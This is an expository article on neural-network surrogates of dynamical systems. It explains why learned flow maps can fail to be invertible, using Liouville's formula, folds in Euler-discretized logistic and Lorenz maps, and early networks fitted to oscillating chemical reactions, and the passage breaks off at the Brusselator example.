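# Neural network models of dynamical systems and the risk of non-invertible learned flow maps

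## Flow maps and when they can be run backwards

A dynamical system is a system that changes over time according to a fixed rule, such as a swinging pendulum, a reacting chemical mixture or the atmosphere. Its state is the list of numbers the rule acts on (for a pendulum, the angle and angular velocity), and its state space is the set of all its possible states. In continuous time, the rule is usually a differential equation, x′ = f(x), where x is the state, x′ is its rate of change, and f, the vector field, assigns a rate of change to every state. Solving the equation from a given starting state produces a trajectory, the system's path through its state space.

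The flow Φ describes all these trajectories with one function, where Φ(t, x) is the state that the system reaches a time t after leaving x. *Neural Vector Field Transformations* (He, 2026) gives two properties that a flow must have. Φ(0, x) equals x, and travelling for a time t and then for a time s leads to the same state as travelling for s + t. Both hold for all real times, including negative ones. Fixing a time step τ gives the flow map, F(x) = Φ(τ, x), which takes the current state to the state one step later.

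A surrogate is a trained model that replaces the true equations or an expensive simulator. Durstewitz, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that work on time series should aim at surrogates that reproduce a system's long-term behaviour as well as its next few values. There are two common ways to build one, and *Continuous Data Assimilation with Learned Surrogate Dynamics* (2026) covers both. A network can learn the rate of change f, which a numerical solver then integrates, or it can learn the flow map directly. Learning the flow map directly suits data that come as short stretches of trajectory. *Solving High-Dimensional Inverse Problems with Auxiliary Uncertainty via Operator Learning* (2023) does this with a deep network that maps the state at one time to the state at the next. The flow map also suits evenly spaced measurements, which is why *Data-Adaptive Learning of Dynamical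 Systems by Matching Transfer Operators and Invariant Measures* (2026) formulates its training objectives in terms of that map, although its final goal is to learn the rate of change.

A network that has learned to predict one time step can forecast many steps by repeatedly taking its own output as the next input, a process called a rollout. Such a network satisfies the addition rule for times only at multiples of its step. For positive multiples this is automatic, since five steps followed by three are eight steps. For negative multiples the network must have an inverse, and an ordinary network need not have one. It is fitted to pairs of states and successors, and its architecture allows it to map two different states to the same successor.

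### Why a smooth differential equation can be reversed

The true flow map cannot send two different states to the same state, because solutions are unique. Suppose that f is Lipschitz continuous, which means that some constant L satisfies |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L|x − y| for all states x and y. Then exactly one trajectory passes through each state (the Cauchy–Lipschitz theorem). Suppose also that two states a and b both reach the state c after a time τ. The time-reversed equation x′ = −f(x) satisfies the same Lipschitz condition, so it too has exactly one solution starting from c. That solution must reach both a and b after a time τ, so a and b are the same state. In geometric terms, as Durstewitz and colleagues write, trajectories in state space never intersect.

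If a system is not smooth, different trajectories can merge, and the flow map then has no inverse. Take a leaking bucket whose water level h obeys h′ = −√h in suitable units. The square root of the level falls at the constant rate 1/2, so a bucket that starts at level h₀ is empty at time 2√h₀. After one unit of time, every bucket that started at 1/4 or lower is empty, and its starting level can't be recovered from its final state. The theorem does not apply because the slope of √h is infinite at h = 0, so no Lipschitz constant exists there. In a smooth system, trajectories can get arbitrarily close but never merge in finite time. Even so, the past can be hard to reconstruct in practice. A pendulum that friction has almost stopped has a unique past, but a tiny error in measuring its present state becomes a large error in the reconstructed earlier state.

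The flow map also has a property that one can check state by state. Its Jacobian is the matrix of partial derivatives of the new state with respect to the old. The determinant of that matrix is the factor by which the map scales small volumes, with a minus sign if the map also turns them into their mirror image. To find it, let J(t) be the Jacobian of Φ(t, x) and let A(t) be the Jacobian of f at the point the trajectory has reached. Then J(0) is the identity matrix and J′ = A(t)J. Over a short time ε this multiplies J by I + εA, whose determinant is 1 + ε·trace(A) up to smaller terms. The trace of A is the divergence of f, so the determinant grows at a relative rate equal to the divergence, and integrating gives Liouville's formula:

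det J(t) = exp( ∫₀ᵗ div f(Φ(s, x)) ds )

The exponential of a real number is positive, so the determinant of a flow map is positive at every state, for every step length. An oscillator with friction, x′ = v and v′ = −x − cv, has divergence −c everywhere, so its flow map multiplies every area by exp(−cτ). With c = 0.5 and τ = 2, that factor is about 0.37. More friction makes it smaller but never zero. If a trained network has a zero or negative determinant at some state, it is not the exact flow map of any smooth differential equation in those variables, even if its forecasts are good.

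### Preimages, folds and what the determinant leaves open

A preimage of a state is any state that the map sends to it. An exact flow map gives each state at most one preimage, or none if the backward solution goes to infinity in less than one step. A non-invertible map gives some states several preimages, usually because it has a fold. In one dimension, the graph of the map rises, turns and comes down again, so states on either side of the turning point map to the same state. In two dimensions, the turning point becomes a curve, and the map lays one side of the curve over the other, like a folded sheet of paper.

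Cui, Bertalan and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Invertibility in Neural Networks via Mixed-Integer Programming*, call this set J₀ and define it, for a differentiable map, as the states where the Jacobian determinant is zero. Many networks consist of rectified linear units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. These networks are piecewise linear, so the determinant can jump from positive to negative without passing through zero. For such networks, Cui and colleagues also include in J₀ any state that has both positive and negative determinants arbitrarily close to it.

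A map can have a zero determinant at a point without folding there. Cui and colleagues give the example x³, whose derivative 3x² is zero at x = 0 but positive on both sides, so the function keeps rising and no two numbers have the same cube. It is invertible but cannot be a flow map. Its inverse, the cube root, has infinite slope at zero, so an error of 0.001 in the successor there becomes an error of 0.1 in the recovered state.

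If the determinant is nonzero everywhere, the inverse function theorem guarantees only that each state has a neighbourhood on which the map is invertible. Cui and colleagues write that an empty J₀ implies global invertibility. This is true on an interval of the real line, because a continuous derivative that never vanishes keeps one sign, but it is false in two or more dimensions. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (eˣ cos y, eˣ sin y) has determinant e²ˣ, which is positive everywhere, yet it winds the plane around the origin, so (x, y) and (x, y + 2π) have the same image.

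Even a constant determinant does not help, and for polynomial maps this became known only in July 2026. The Jacobian conjecture held that a polynomial map with a constant, nonzero determinant must have a polynomial inverse. Cook (2026), in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, describes the counterexample that the mathematician Levent Alpöge found with the AI model Claude Fable 5. It sends (x, y, z) to the point with coordinates

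(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy),

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy),

2x − 3x²y − x³z.

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 at every point, and exchanging two of the outputs makes it +2. *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) lists three points that the map sends to (−1/4, 0, 0): (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2). Substitution confirms this, and Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, also checked the map in the proof assistant Isabelle. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, constructs such maps in every dimension from three upward and shows that they fail to be one-to-one only through points that escape to infinity. That explanation concerns the map on the whole space. The map can still fail to be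 one-to-one on a bounded region, since all three points above lie within a distance of 7 from the origin.

If a network's determinant is positive everywhere on a fine grid, that is good evidence against folds, but it doesn't prove that distant states have different successors. The true flow is globally invertible because solutions are unique, and its positive determinant is only a consequence. Checking a network for global invertibility requires either searching for pairs of states that it maps to the same successor, as Cui and colleagues do with integer programming, or bounding how much the network can shrink the distance between two states.

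### The logistic equation, exactly and by Euler's method

The logistic equation x′ = x(1 − x) describes a population that grows quickly while it is small and levels off at the equilibrium x = 1. It has an exact solution. The ratio x/(1 − x) grows by the factor e^τ in a time τ, which gives the flow map

F(x) = x e^τ / (1 + x(e^τ − 1)).

The map's derivative is e^τ divided by the square of 1 + x(e^τ − 1). This is positive for populations of zero or more, so the map is increasing there and larger populations stay larger. The slope at the equilibrium x = 1 is e^(−τ), which matches Liouville's formula because the divergence 1 − 2x equals −1 at that point.

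Euler's method, the simplest numerical solver, replaces the exact step with a straight one at the current rate of change:

E(x) = x + τx(1 − x).

The graph of this map is a parabola that rises until x = (1 + τ)/(2τ) and then falls. Two different states have the same successor whenever they add up to (1 + τ)/τ. The equilibrium x = 1 maps to itself, so its other preimage is 1/τ.

| Step τ | Turning point | Second preimage of x = 1 | Slope of Euler map at x = 1 | Slope of exact map at x = 1 |
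| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 5.5 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.905 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.607 |
| 1 | 1 | merges with x = 1 | 0 | 0.368 |
| 1.5 | 0.833 | 0.667 | −0.5 | 0.223 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.135 |

The Euler map is therefore not invertible on the whole line, whatever the step. This does no harm when the step is small, because the fold lies far from any population the model will reach. Cui and colleagues likewise observe that, for a general quadratic rate of change, the unwanted preimage goes to infinity as the step shrinks. As the step grows, the fold moves toward the equilibrium and reaches it at τ = 1.

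The equilibrium stays stable until τ = 2, because an equilibrium of a one-dimensional map attracts nearby states as long as the slope there lies between −1 and 1, and the Euler slope is 1 − τ. Between τ = 1 and τ = 2, the simulation still settles at the right value, but it does so by alternating from one side of the equilibrium to the other. With τ = 1.5 and a start at 0.9, the Euler map produces 1.035, 0.981, 1.009 and 0.995, while the exact map produces 0.976, 0.994 and 0.999, always staying below 1. No one-dimensional flow can cross an equilibrium, because a trajectory would have to pass through x = 1, and a trajectory that is at an equilibrium stays there. Checking only whether the simulation converges, and to what value, would not reveal this error.

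The Euler map also cannot be run backwards uniquely over the same range of step sizes. With τ = 1.5, it sends a population of 2/3 to 1 and leaves a population of 1 unchanged, so a population of 1 could have come from either value. Under the differential equation, a population that starts at 2/3 approaches 1 but never reaches it.

### How much error an invertible map can absorb

Suppose now that a network N approximates a true flow map F on some region. The lower Lipschitz constant of F is the largest number m for which

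|F(x) − F(y)| ≥ m|x − y|

holds for all x and y in the region. It is the smallest factor by which F shrinks any distance. Cui and colleagues point out that a positive m makes a map invertible, and that 1/m is then the Lipschitz constant of the inverse, the most by which running the map backwards can magnify an error.

Write e(x) = N(x) − F(x) for the network's error, and let ε be the Lipschitz constant of e, so that |e(x) − e(y)| ≤ ε|x − y|. The triangle inequality gives

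|N(x) − N(y)| ≥ |F(x) − F(y)| − |e(x) − e(y)| ≥ (m − ε)|x − y|.

If ε is smaller than m, the right-hand side is positive for any two different states, so the network is invertible on the region. Unlike the determinant test, this argument works in any number of dimensions and rules out both folds and distant states that map to the same point. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. For example, if the true map is x and the network computes 3x, the error 2x has Lipschitz constant 2, which is larger than m = 1, but the network is still invertible.

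For a flow, a lower bound on m follows from the distance d(t) between two trajectories. Their rates of change differ by at most L·d, so the distance cannot shrink at a relative rate faster than L. Hence d(τ) ≥ exp(−Lτ)·d(0), and m is at least exp(−Lτ), provided the trajectories stay where L applies. This bound is 0.90 for Lτ = 0.1, 0.37 for Lτ = 1 and 0.0067 for Lτ = 5. It is exact for the decaying system x′ = −Lx but pessimistic for others. A frictionless oscillator, x′ = v and v′ = −x, has L = 1 but rotates its state space, so it preserves all distances and m is 1 for every step. Contraction reduces the tolerance for error, and the bound describes the worst case. A system in which one variable decays very quickly can thus leave a network almost no room for error in that direction, even at a step that looks short for the other variables.

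The same argument yields a criterion for Euler's method. The Euler map x + τf(x) can be treated as an approximation to the identity map, which has lower Lipschitz constant 1, with error τf, which has Lipschitz constant τL. The Euler map is therefore invertible whenever τL is below 1. For the logistic equation on the interval from 0 to 1, the slope 1 − 2x never exceeds 1 in size, so L = 1 and the criterion guarantees invertibility for every step below 1. This bound cannot be improved, because the fold reaches the interval at τ = 1. The criterion is too strict for x′ = +Lx, where Euler's method gives (1 + τL)x, which is invertible for every step. For x′ = −Lx, the method gives (1 − τL)x, which sends every state to zero when τL = 1. For longer steps this map is invertible again, but its slope is negative, so its iterates jump from one side of the equilibrium to the other, as the logistic ones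 did. A flow map cannot do this, so invertibility is necessary but not sufficient for a map to be a flow map.

The inequality constrains how the error changes from state to state, whereas training and testing usually measure how large the error is. These are different quantities. Let the true map be F(x) = 0.2x, which is the flow map of x′ = −x for a step of about 1.6, and let the network have learned

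N(x) = 0.2x + 0.01 sin(50x).

The prediction error never exceeds 0.01, but the network's slope is 0.2 + 0.5 cos(50x), which varies between 0.7 and −0.3. Because the slope changes sign, different states can have the same successor. For example, 0.0203, 0.0628 and 0.1053 are all mapped to 0.0126. In the inequality, m is 0.2 and ε is 0.5. A smaller prediction error would not by itself make the map invertible, since an error of 0.0001 sin(5000x) is a hundred times smaller but gives the same range of slopes. Adding 0.01 sin(50x) to the less strongly contracting map 0.9x leaves it invertible, because the slope stays at 0.4 or more.

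Trained networks may rarely wiggle so fast, and if they don't, small errors do give some protection. If an error on the real line stays below δ in size and its second derivative stays below K, an inequality due to Jacques Hadamard shows that the error's slope cannot exceed √(2δK). The network is then invertible if δ is below m²/(2K). This limit is proportional to m², which makes it demanding for contracting systems. With K = 1 and m = 0.0067, the error has to stay below about 0.00002. The argument does not cover networks of rectified linear units, because they have kinks where no second derivative exists.

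General approximation theorems do not guarantee that a learned map is invertible either, because a network can closely match the values of an invertible map without being invertible itself. *Rigorously Characterizing Dynamics with Machine Learning* (2025) starts from the classical result that some feedforward network approximates a given continuous map to any chosen accuracy. It notes that this is not enough, in general, to identify the map's invariant sets, which are the sets of states that the map sends exactly onto themselves. It then proves that the approximation does preserve a coarser description of the dynamics.

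### Where non-invertibility comes from

A learned flow map can lose its inverse in three ways, and the remedies differ.

A learned flow map can inherit non-invertibility from a coarse integrator or from data produced by one. For example, if a network is trained on a simulation of the logistic equation with Euler steps of 1.5, the training set pairs both 2/3 and 1 with the successor 1. The better the network fits these data, the more surely it is two-to-one. More data or a larger network only reproduces the error more exactly, and a network with an invertible architecture would have to get some of the pairs wrong. The solution is to simulate with smaller steps. Fifteen Euler steps of 0.1 cover the same time, and their composition is invertible between 0 and 1 because each step is. In two dimensions, a coarse step can do much worse than overshoot the equilibrium. Edward Lorenz showed this in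 1989 with an Euler scheme that made an orderly system chaotic.

Fitting can also create a fold where the data contain none, as the sine ripple does. The risk is greatest where data are sparse. *On instabilities in neural network-based physics simulators* (2024) analyzes the simplest case, in which gradient descent trains a single linear layer to reproduce a linear map. In directions that the training states never explore, the gradient is zero and the weights keep their random starting values. The data therefore determine only some of the learned matrix's eigenvalues, and the rest are left over from the initialization. The paper focuses on the risk that these leftover eigenvalues may be unstable, but they also matter for invertibility. A leftover eigenvalue of zero collapses a whole direction to a point, and a single negative one can give the determinant the wrong sign, all without affecting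 the training error. The paper also notes that a stable system makes the problem worse, because its trajectories soon settle into a small part of state space and leave the rest without data. Strong contraction therefore makes the data sparser as well as lowering m. Possible remedies include sampling more widely, controlling the network's slopes and using layers that are invertible by construction.

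Finally, the observed variables may not have an invertible map to learn. If only the position x of the frictionless oscillator is recorded, the position one step later is x cos τ + v sin τ, which depends on the unrecorded velocity v. A network that minimizes squared error will learn the average of this expression over the velocities that occur with x. If the data come from oscillators at random points of their cycles, v and −v are equally common at each x, so the average is x cos τ. When τ is a quarter of a period, cos τ is zero, and the best possible predictor sends every position to zero. This predictor is non-invertible even though the underlying flow is an invertible rotation and there is no integration or training error.

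A pair of successive positions of the oscillator supplies the missing information. Successive positions obey xₙ₊₁ = 2 cos τ · xₙ − xₙ₋₁, so the map from one pair to the next has determinant 1 and is therefore invertible. Durstewitz and colleagues describe the general technique, delay embedding, which uses a list of past measurements in place of the full state, and the conditions under which theorems guarantee that this restores a one-to-one correspondence. The choice of measurement can matter a good deal. Cui and colleagues consider the Euler-discretized Brusselator, a model of an oscillating chemical reaction with two concentrations, x and y. Two successive nonzero values of x determine y uniquely, but two successive values of y give a quadratic equation for x, which can have two real solutions.

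## Lorenz's Euler map: how a large time step creates folds and chaos

Long time steps save computing time, so they are attractive for simulations with many variables, such as weather forecasts. In *Computational chaos* (1989), the meteorologist Edward Lorenz took two small systems whose exact solutions are orderly and showed that Euler's method with long time steps can make them chaotic, meaning that tiny differences between states grow exponentially while the states themselves stay bounded. Every error comes from the numerical scheme and its time step, since no network is involved.

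The first system has two variables:

x′ = ax − xy

y′ = −y + x²

Lorenz derived this two-variable system from his three-variable system of 1963 by letting one parameter go to infinity and rescaling the rest, and he set a = 0.36. With this value, every trajectory that starts with a positive x settles at the equilibrium (0.6, 0.36), and every trajectory that starts with a negative x settles at (−0.6, 0.36). No trajectory can cross x = 0, because x′ is zero there.

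Euler's method with step τ turns the system into the map

xₙ₊₁ = (1 + aτ)xₙ − τxₙyₙ

yₙ₊₁ = (1 − τ)yₙ + τxₙ²

An Euler step leaves a state unchanged exactly when both rates of change are zero there. The map therefore has the same equilibria as the differential equation, however long the step, but the step length affects whether nearby states approach them.

### How the equilibrium loses its stability

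The Jacobian of the Euler map has the first row (1 + aτ − τy, −τx) and the second row (2τx, 1 − τ). At (0.6, 0.36), y equals a and x² is 0.36, so the first entry is 1 and the determinant is

1 · (1 − τ) + 2τ² · 0.36 = 1 − τ + 0.72τ².

The diagonal entries sum to 2 − τ, so the eigenvalues are 1 − 0.5τ ± 0.686τi. They are complex for every time step τ, so nearby states circle the equilibrium. The determinant equals the squared magnitude of each eigenvalue, so states spiral inward when it is below 1 and outward when it is above 1. It equals 1 when 0.72τ² = τ, which gives τ = 1/0.72 ≈ 1.38889.

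The exact flow map never has this problem. The divergence at the equilibrium is −1, so by Liouville's formula its Jacobian determinant there is exp(−τ). At τ = 1.38889, the exact map shrinks small areas around the equilibrium to a quarter of their size, while the Euler map leaves their size unchanged.

Just above this step, the simulation settles on a small closed curve around the equilibrium. The map sends this curve, called an invariant circle, onto itself. The appearance of such a circle when an equilibrium loses stability in this way is a Hopf bifurcation. The eigenvalues there correspond to a rotation of about 72 degrees per step, so a full turn takes roughly five steps. The simulation therefore shows a sustained oscillation with a period of about seven time units, although the original system has none.

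A fold does not cause this first error. The determinant at the equilibrium never falls below 0.65, so the map is locally invertible there at every step length. Frouzakis, Kevrekidis and Peckham (2003) point out in *A route to computational chaos revisited* that the dynamics near a Hopf bifurcation are always locally invertible. An invertible surrogate could therefore have the same error.

The circle grows as τ increases. It is smooth at τ = 1.55 and still smooth at 1.775, although its corners are by then so sharp that they look like cusps. At 1.785 the attractor, the set on which the simulation settles, crosses itself, and Lorenz wrote of having "virtually caught chaos" there as it formed. The chaos is plain at 1.91, where Lorenz calculated a positive Lyapunov exponent, which means that nearby states separate exponentially on average. Explaining the corners and crossings requires looking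 at where the map folds the plane.

### One preimage or three

The preimages of a state (X, Y) can be found by solving the second Euler equation for y and substituting the result into the first. For τ above 1, this gives a cubic equation for x:

τ²x³/(τ − 1) − (1 + aτ + τY/(τ − 1))x + X = 0

Each real root of the cubic gives one preimage, and there are one or three real roots, except in borderline cases where two merge. If X is positive and there are three real roots, two are positive and one is negative, because the roots sum to zero and their product is negative. If there is only one real root, it is negative. A successor with positive X therefore has either two preimages with positive x or none, as in a simple fold.

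At τ = 1.775, for example, the map sends three states to the equilibrium (0.6, 0.36): the equilibrium itself, (0.280, −0.285) and (−0.880, 1.308). The third state is on the opposite side of x = 0 from the equilibrium.

The fold appears on the right-hand side of the plane at τ = 1. For steps up to that length, no two states with x > 0 and y < a + 1/τ map to the same next state. When τ exceeds 1, the factor 1 − τ in the second equation is negative, so y overshoots, much as the population did in the logistic example. Between τ = 1 and τ = 1.389, the map is therefore non-invertible on the right-hand side, but simulations that start near the equilibrium still converge to it.

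Setting the Jacobian determinant to zero gives the critical curve J₀. For τ above 1 it is the parabola

y = a + 1/τ − 2τx²/(τ − 1).

At τ = 1.775, the fold's right-hand branch is at x = 0.35 when it is level with the equilibrium, which is 0.25 away. Unlike in the logistic case, the fold stays away from the equilibrium, but a large enough circle around the equilibrium will cross the fold.

*Noninvertible Maps* (Gardini and Mira, 2010) describes the inverse of such a map as a stack of sheets over the plane, one for each preimage, joined in pairs along folds. These folds project onto the image of J₀, which Frouzakis and colleagues call J₁. When a state moves across J₁, two of its preimages meet on J₀ and disappear, or two new ones appear. To picture the Lorenz map at τ = 1.775, Frouzakis and colleagues suggest folding the left part of the plane over J₀ onto the right part, then rotating it by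 roughly 90 degrees so that the crease lands on J₁.

At that step the invariant circle crosses J₀ at two points, and the map sends some states from inside the circle to the outside and others from the outside in. An invertible map of the plane sends the inside of an invariant circle onto itself, so it cannot move states across the circle.

### How a smooth curve gains cusps and loops

At each point of J₀, the Jacobian sends one direction to zero. The effect on a curve that crosses J₀ depends on the angle of crossing, and the simplest fold, the map from (u, v) to (u, v²), is enough to show why. It folds the plane along the line v = 0, where the direction it sends to zero is the v direction. Consider the smooth curve (s³ − μs, s), where s runs along the curve and μ is a fixed number that tilts it. Its image is

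(s³ − μs, s²).

If μ is negative, the image is smooth and never crosses itself. If μ is zero, the image is (s³, s²), which has a cusp at the origin. If μ is positive, the points at s = √μ and s = −√μ both map to (0, μ), so the image contains a loop. The original curve crosses the fold in the direction (−μ, 1). The cusp therefore forms exactly when this is the direction that the Jacobian sends to zero, and the loop forms when the curve tilts past that direction.

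Frouzakis and colleagues use the same criterion for the Lorenz map, drawing on an earlier analysis of folding in the plane, *On some properties of invariant sets of two-dimensional noninvertible maps* (1997). If the curve is part of a set that the map sends onto itself, one loop produces infinitely many, because each step maps the existing loops to new places.

A flow map cannot create loops or cusps. It is one-to-one, so it cannot make a curve cross itself, and its Jacobian determinant is never zero, so it keeps smooth curves smooth. Invertibility alone rules out loops but not cusps. For example, the map from (u, v) to (u, v³) is invertible but turns the parabola (s², s) into the cusp (s², s³).

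The criterion also works in a system with no connection to Euler's method. Maistrenko, Maistrenko and Mosekilde (2003), in *Torus breakdown in noninvertible maps*, studied two coupled logistic maps whose critical curves are the lines x = 0.5 and y = 0.5. On each line, the Jacobian sends the perpendicular direction to zero, so cusps should form when an invariant curve crosses the line at a right angle. With the nonlinearity parameter at 3.86, they found no cusps at a coupling strength of 0.90448, cusps at 0.90452 and loops at 0.90455.

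### The circle breaks before it has cusps

Lorenz proposed the simplest possible sequence from the smooth circle to chaos, but did not claim that it actually occurs. As the time step grows, the circle moves further across J₀ and its corners sharpen until they become cusps at a critical step length. At larger steps, the attractor has loops and is chaotic.

Frouzakis and colleagues examined the narrow range of time steps around 1.78 and found a more complicated sequence of changes. At τ ≈ 1.776243, two periodic orbits appear close to the circle, each consisting of 37 states that the map visits in turn. One orbit attracts all nearby states. The other is a saddle, which attracts states along some directions and repels them along others. For a short range of steps, the circle and the attracting orbit coexist, and the starting state determines which of them a simulation ends on.

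Each saddle point has two curves through it: a stable manifold, along which states approach the point, and an unstable manifold, along which they leave it. The stable manifolds form the boundary between the states that end on the circle and those that end on the periodic orbit. As τ increases, the circle and this boundary move closer together until they collide at τ ≈ 1.776878, and the circle ceases to exist. The circle has no cusps at the collision. Cusps form later, on the unstable manifolds of the saddle points.

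| Step τ | What happens to the Euler map | Can it happen in an invertible map? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.38889 | The equilibrium loses stability and an invariant circle forms | Yes |
| 1.776243 | Two period-37 orbits, one attracting and one a saddle, appear near the circle | Yes, but not with points of one orbit on both sides of the circle |
| 1.776878 | The circle collides with the boundary of its basin and breaks up | Yes |
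| 1.779444 | The attracting period-37 orbit loses stability and a small circle forms around each of its points | Yes |
| 1.78373 | The unstable manifolds begin a second crossing of the stable ones | Yes |
| 1.78428 | Cusps form on the unstable manifolds, and loops follow | No |
| by 1.785 | A chaotic attractor with loops has appeared | Not with loops |
| 1.7866262 | The period-37 orbits merge and vanish, which leaves only the chaotic attractor | Yes |

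The first crossing of stable and unstable manifolds ends at τ ≈ 1.776881, only 0.000003 above the time step at which it begins. In that interval, some states move chaotically for a long time before they settle on the periodic orbit. As τ increases, chaotic motion therefore appears before any cusp forms, but the chaotic attractor appears only after the cusps. The transition to chaos takes place over a range of time steps rather than at Lorenz's single critical step.

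The evidence is numerical, and non-invertibility made it harder to obtain. The stable manifolds have to be traced backwards, but each state can have three preimages, so the number of pieces grows exponentially over 37 steps. Frouzakis and colleagues could not realistically calculate these manifolds in full, so they inferred the crossings from the shape of the unstable manifolds.

They also give a general reason to expect the circle to break first. If the motion on the circle never repeated, the map would copy a single cusp to a new place at every step, until there were cusps arbitrarily close to every point. They think such a circle is highly unlikely to exist, but do not prove that it cannot. The number 37 has no special importance. Lorenz chose a = 0.36 because it seemed to avoid periodic behaviour, and for other values of a they expect the circle to meet orbits of different, often shorter,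 periods.

### Which errors require a fold

Chaos by itself does not show that a map is non-invertible. Maistrenko and colleagues review several ways an invariant circle can break up and give way to chaos in invertible maps of the plane. The curves involved can wrinkle or wind into spirals in those maps, but they cannot cross themselves. Frouzakis and colleagues note more generally that if the attracting set never touched J₀, invertible maps could reproduce all its bifurcations.

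Conversely, loops do not prove that the motion is chaotic. Lorenz argued, though not rigorously, that an attractor must be chaotic if the map sends two of its points to the same point. Maistrenko and colleagues found closed curves with loops where every nearby state still settled into a periodic orbit on the curve, with a negative Lyapunov exponent. This is consistent with Lorenz's principle because the attractor is the periodic orbit, not the whole curve. In the Euler map, too, the first loops disappear as the unstable manifolds approach the small circles.

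Some errors on this route can occur in an invertible map but not in the flow of a differential equation in x and y. If a flow map returned a state to its starting point after 37 steps, that state would lie on a closed trajectory, and every other state on the trajectory would also return after 37 steps. A flow map therefore cannot have an isolated attracting orbit of 37 points. A smooth differential equation in two variables that does not change with time also cannot produce chaos, because its trajectories cannot cross in the plane.

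Non-invertibility can also split a basin of attraction, the set of starting states that lead to a given attractor, into separate islands. Gardini and Mira explain that when part of one basin moves across J₁, it gains a pair of preimages. These can lie deep inside another basin, and they have preimages of their own. Frouzakis and colleagues show such islands for the Euler map at a = 0.45 and τ = 1.563, where a period-6 orbit coexists with an invariant circle. In the true system, all states with positive x end at the same equilibrium.

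### What a correct equilibrium can hide

A long time step can still distort the dynamics when the solver is more accurate. Lorenz's second system is x′ = x − y − x³ and y′ = x − x²y, in which every trajectory except the equilibrium at the origin approaches the unit circle. Euler's method again produces chaos. Lorenz then tried a fourth-order Runge–Kutta scheme, which evaluates the rate of change four times per step and is far more accurate when steps are short. One trip around the true circle takes about 7.26 time units, so a step of τ = 0.91 gives about eight steps per trip. At that step size the scheme produced a smooth closed curve, but Lorenz commented that "as a drawing of a circle it leaves much to be desired". With steps of 1.6 and 1.7, the attractor did not resemble a circle at all.

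The first system is the more worrying case for surrogates because some natural tests would not detect the error. At τ = 1.55, the Euler map has the correct equilibrium, and its one-step prediction error is less than 0.0015 for states within 0.001 of that equilibrium, so a surrogate with the same errors would look accurate there. But the exact flow map shrinks small deviations from the equilibrium by an average factor of 0.46 per step, while the Euler map enlarges them by a factor of 1.09. An Euler rollout that starts near the equilibrium therefore drifts away from it and ends on the invariant circle.

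The eigenvalues of the model's Jacobian at the equilibrium would reveal this error without any rollout. But they only describe the dynamics near the equilibrium, so finding the other attractors requires rollouts from many starting points. At τ = 1.785, Lorenz followed a single orbit from near the equilibrium and saw the chaotic attractor. Frouzakis and colleagues traced the unstable manifolds of the saddle points and found a stable orbit of period 407 at the same time step.

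## Networks trained on oscillating chemical reactions

Lorenz knew the exact equations his map was meant to follow. When a network is fitted to measurements, the exact equations are usually unknown, so a false oscillation or a fold is harder to recognise. Chemical engineers met this problem in the early 1990s, when they began fitting networks to oscillating reactions.

One such reaction is the dissolving of copper in phosphoric acid under a controlled voltage. In *Discrete- Vs. Continuous-Time Nonlinear Signal Processing of Cu Electrodissolution Data*, Rico-Martínez, Krischer and Kevrekidis (1992) report that as the voltage changes, the copper first dissolves at a steady rate and then at a rate that oscillates. The oscillation then undergoes a period doubling, in which it alternates between two different swings and so takes twice as long to repeat. Further doublings lead to apparently chaotic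 motion, and a reverse sequence leads back to simple oscillations.

The group's first network for this reaction dates from 1990. Hudson and Kevrekidis (1995) recount in *Application of Nonlinear Signal Process Techniques* that it had an extra input for the operating condition, so one network could model how the behaviour changes with that condition. But networks that predict the state a fixed interval ahead often could not reproduce the observed sequence of bifurcations. Rico-Martínez and colleagues attribute this to the map being discrete.

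A limit cycle of a differential equation is a single closed trajectory whose period doubles at one parameter value. In a fixed-interval map, the same cycle is an invariant circle made of infinitely many states. A fitted map need not behave the same way at all of these states, so the circle can break up, or its dynamics can settle onto a finite set of points, before it doubles.

A Poincaré map avoids part of the problem. It records the state only when the trajectory crosses a chosen surface, so a limit cycle becomes a single fixed point, which can undergo period doubling as in any map. But a reaction at steady state does not keep crossing the surface, so a Poincaré map cannot show how the oscillation begins. To model this onset, Rico-Martínez and colleagues trained a network to represent the rate of change, inside a larger network that works like a numerical integrator. This model correctly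 reproduced the bifurcation diagram of the copper data.

In *Identification of Continuous-Time Dynamical Systems*, Farber, Lapedes and colleagues use four copies of the same small network to compute the rates of change for a fourth-order Runge–Kutta integrator. Training adjusts the copies' shared weights until the integrated step matches the next measurement. For stiff systems, in which some variables change much faster than others, they use an implicit integrator, where the next state appears on both sides of the equation.

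### Folds as a warning sign

The group's interest in non-invertibility grew out of its work on adaptive control, the study of controllers that adjust themselves while they run. Hudson and Kevrekidis write that this work made them realise a network fitted to a time series can give a state several preimages. They call this a pathology that one should test for before trusting the network's predictions.

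Rico-Martinez, Kevrekidis and Adomaitis (1993), in *Noninvertibility in neural networks*, turned the idea into a method that searches the fitted model for states where the backward dynamics is not unique, and uses them to bound the range in which the predictions are valid. By 2000 the group had also proposed using this analysis to guide the collection of more training data. A fold near the states of interest marks a place where the network is certainly wrong, so measurements from there could correct it. However, a region without folds may still contain large errors, including the false oscillation that Lorenz's map shows before any fold matters.

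Hudson and Kevrekidis describe the software the calculations needed, an experimental version of their simulation package that computed critical curves and tracked the growing number of preimages.

Gicquel, Anderson and Kevrekidis (1998), in *Noninvertibility and resonance in discrete-time neural networks for time-series processing*, studied a two-dimensional network model of an oscillator. They found that the way the model's invariant circles and the periodic points on them interact with the critical curves is crucial in organising its bifurcations.

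### The Brusselator's three preimages

Cui and colleagues returned to the subject with a reaction simple enough for exact algebra. They presented early results in 2020, in *Connections between Residual Networks and Explicit Numerical Integrators*, and the fuller study in 2023. The reaction is the Brusselator, whose two concentrations obey

x′ = a + x²y − (b + 1)x

y′ = bx − x²y.

The constants a and b represent supplies of raw material. The term x²y describes a step in which the first substance speeds up its own production by consuming the second. Cui and colleagues set a = 1, which puts the steady state at (1, b). At this point, the rates have divergence b − 2 and their Jacobian has determinant 1, so when b rises above 2, the steady state becomes unstable and the reaction starts to oscillate.

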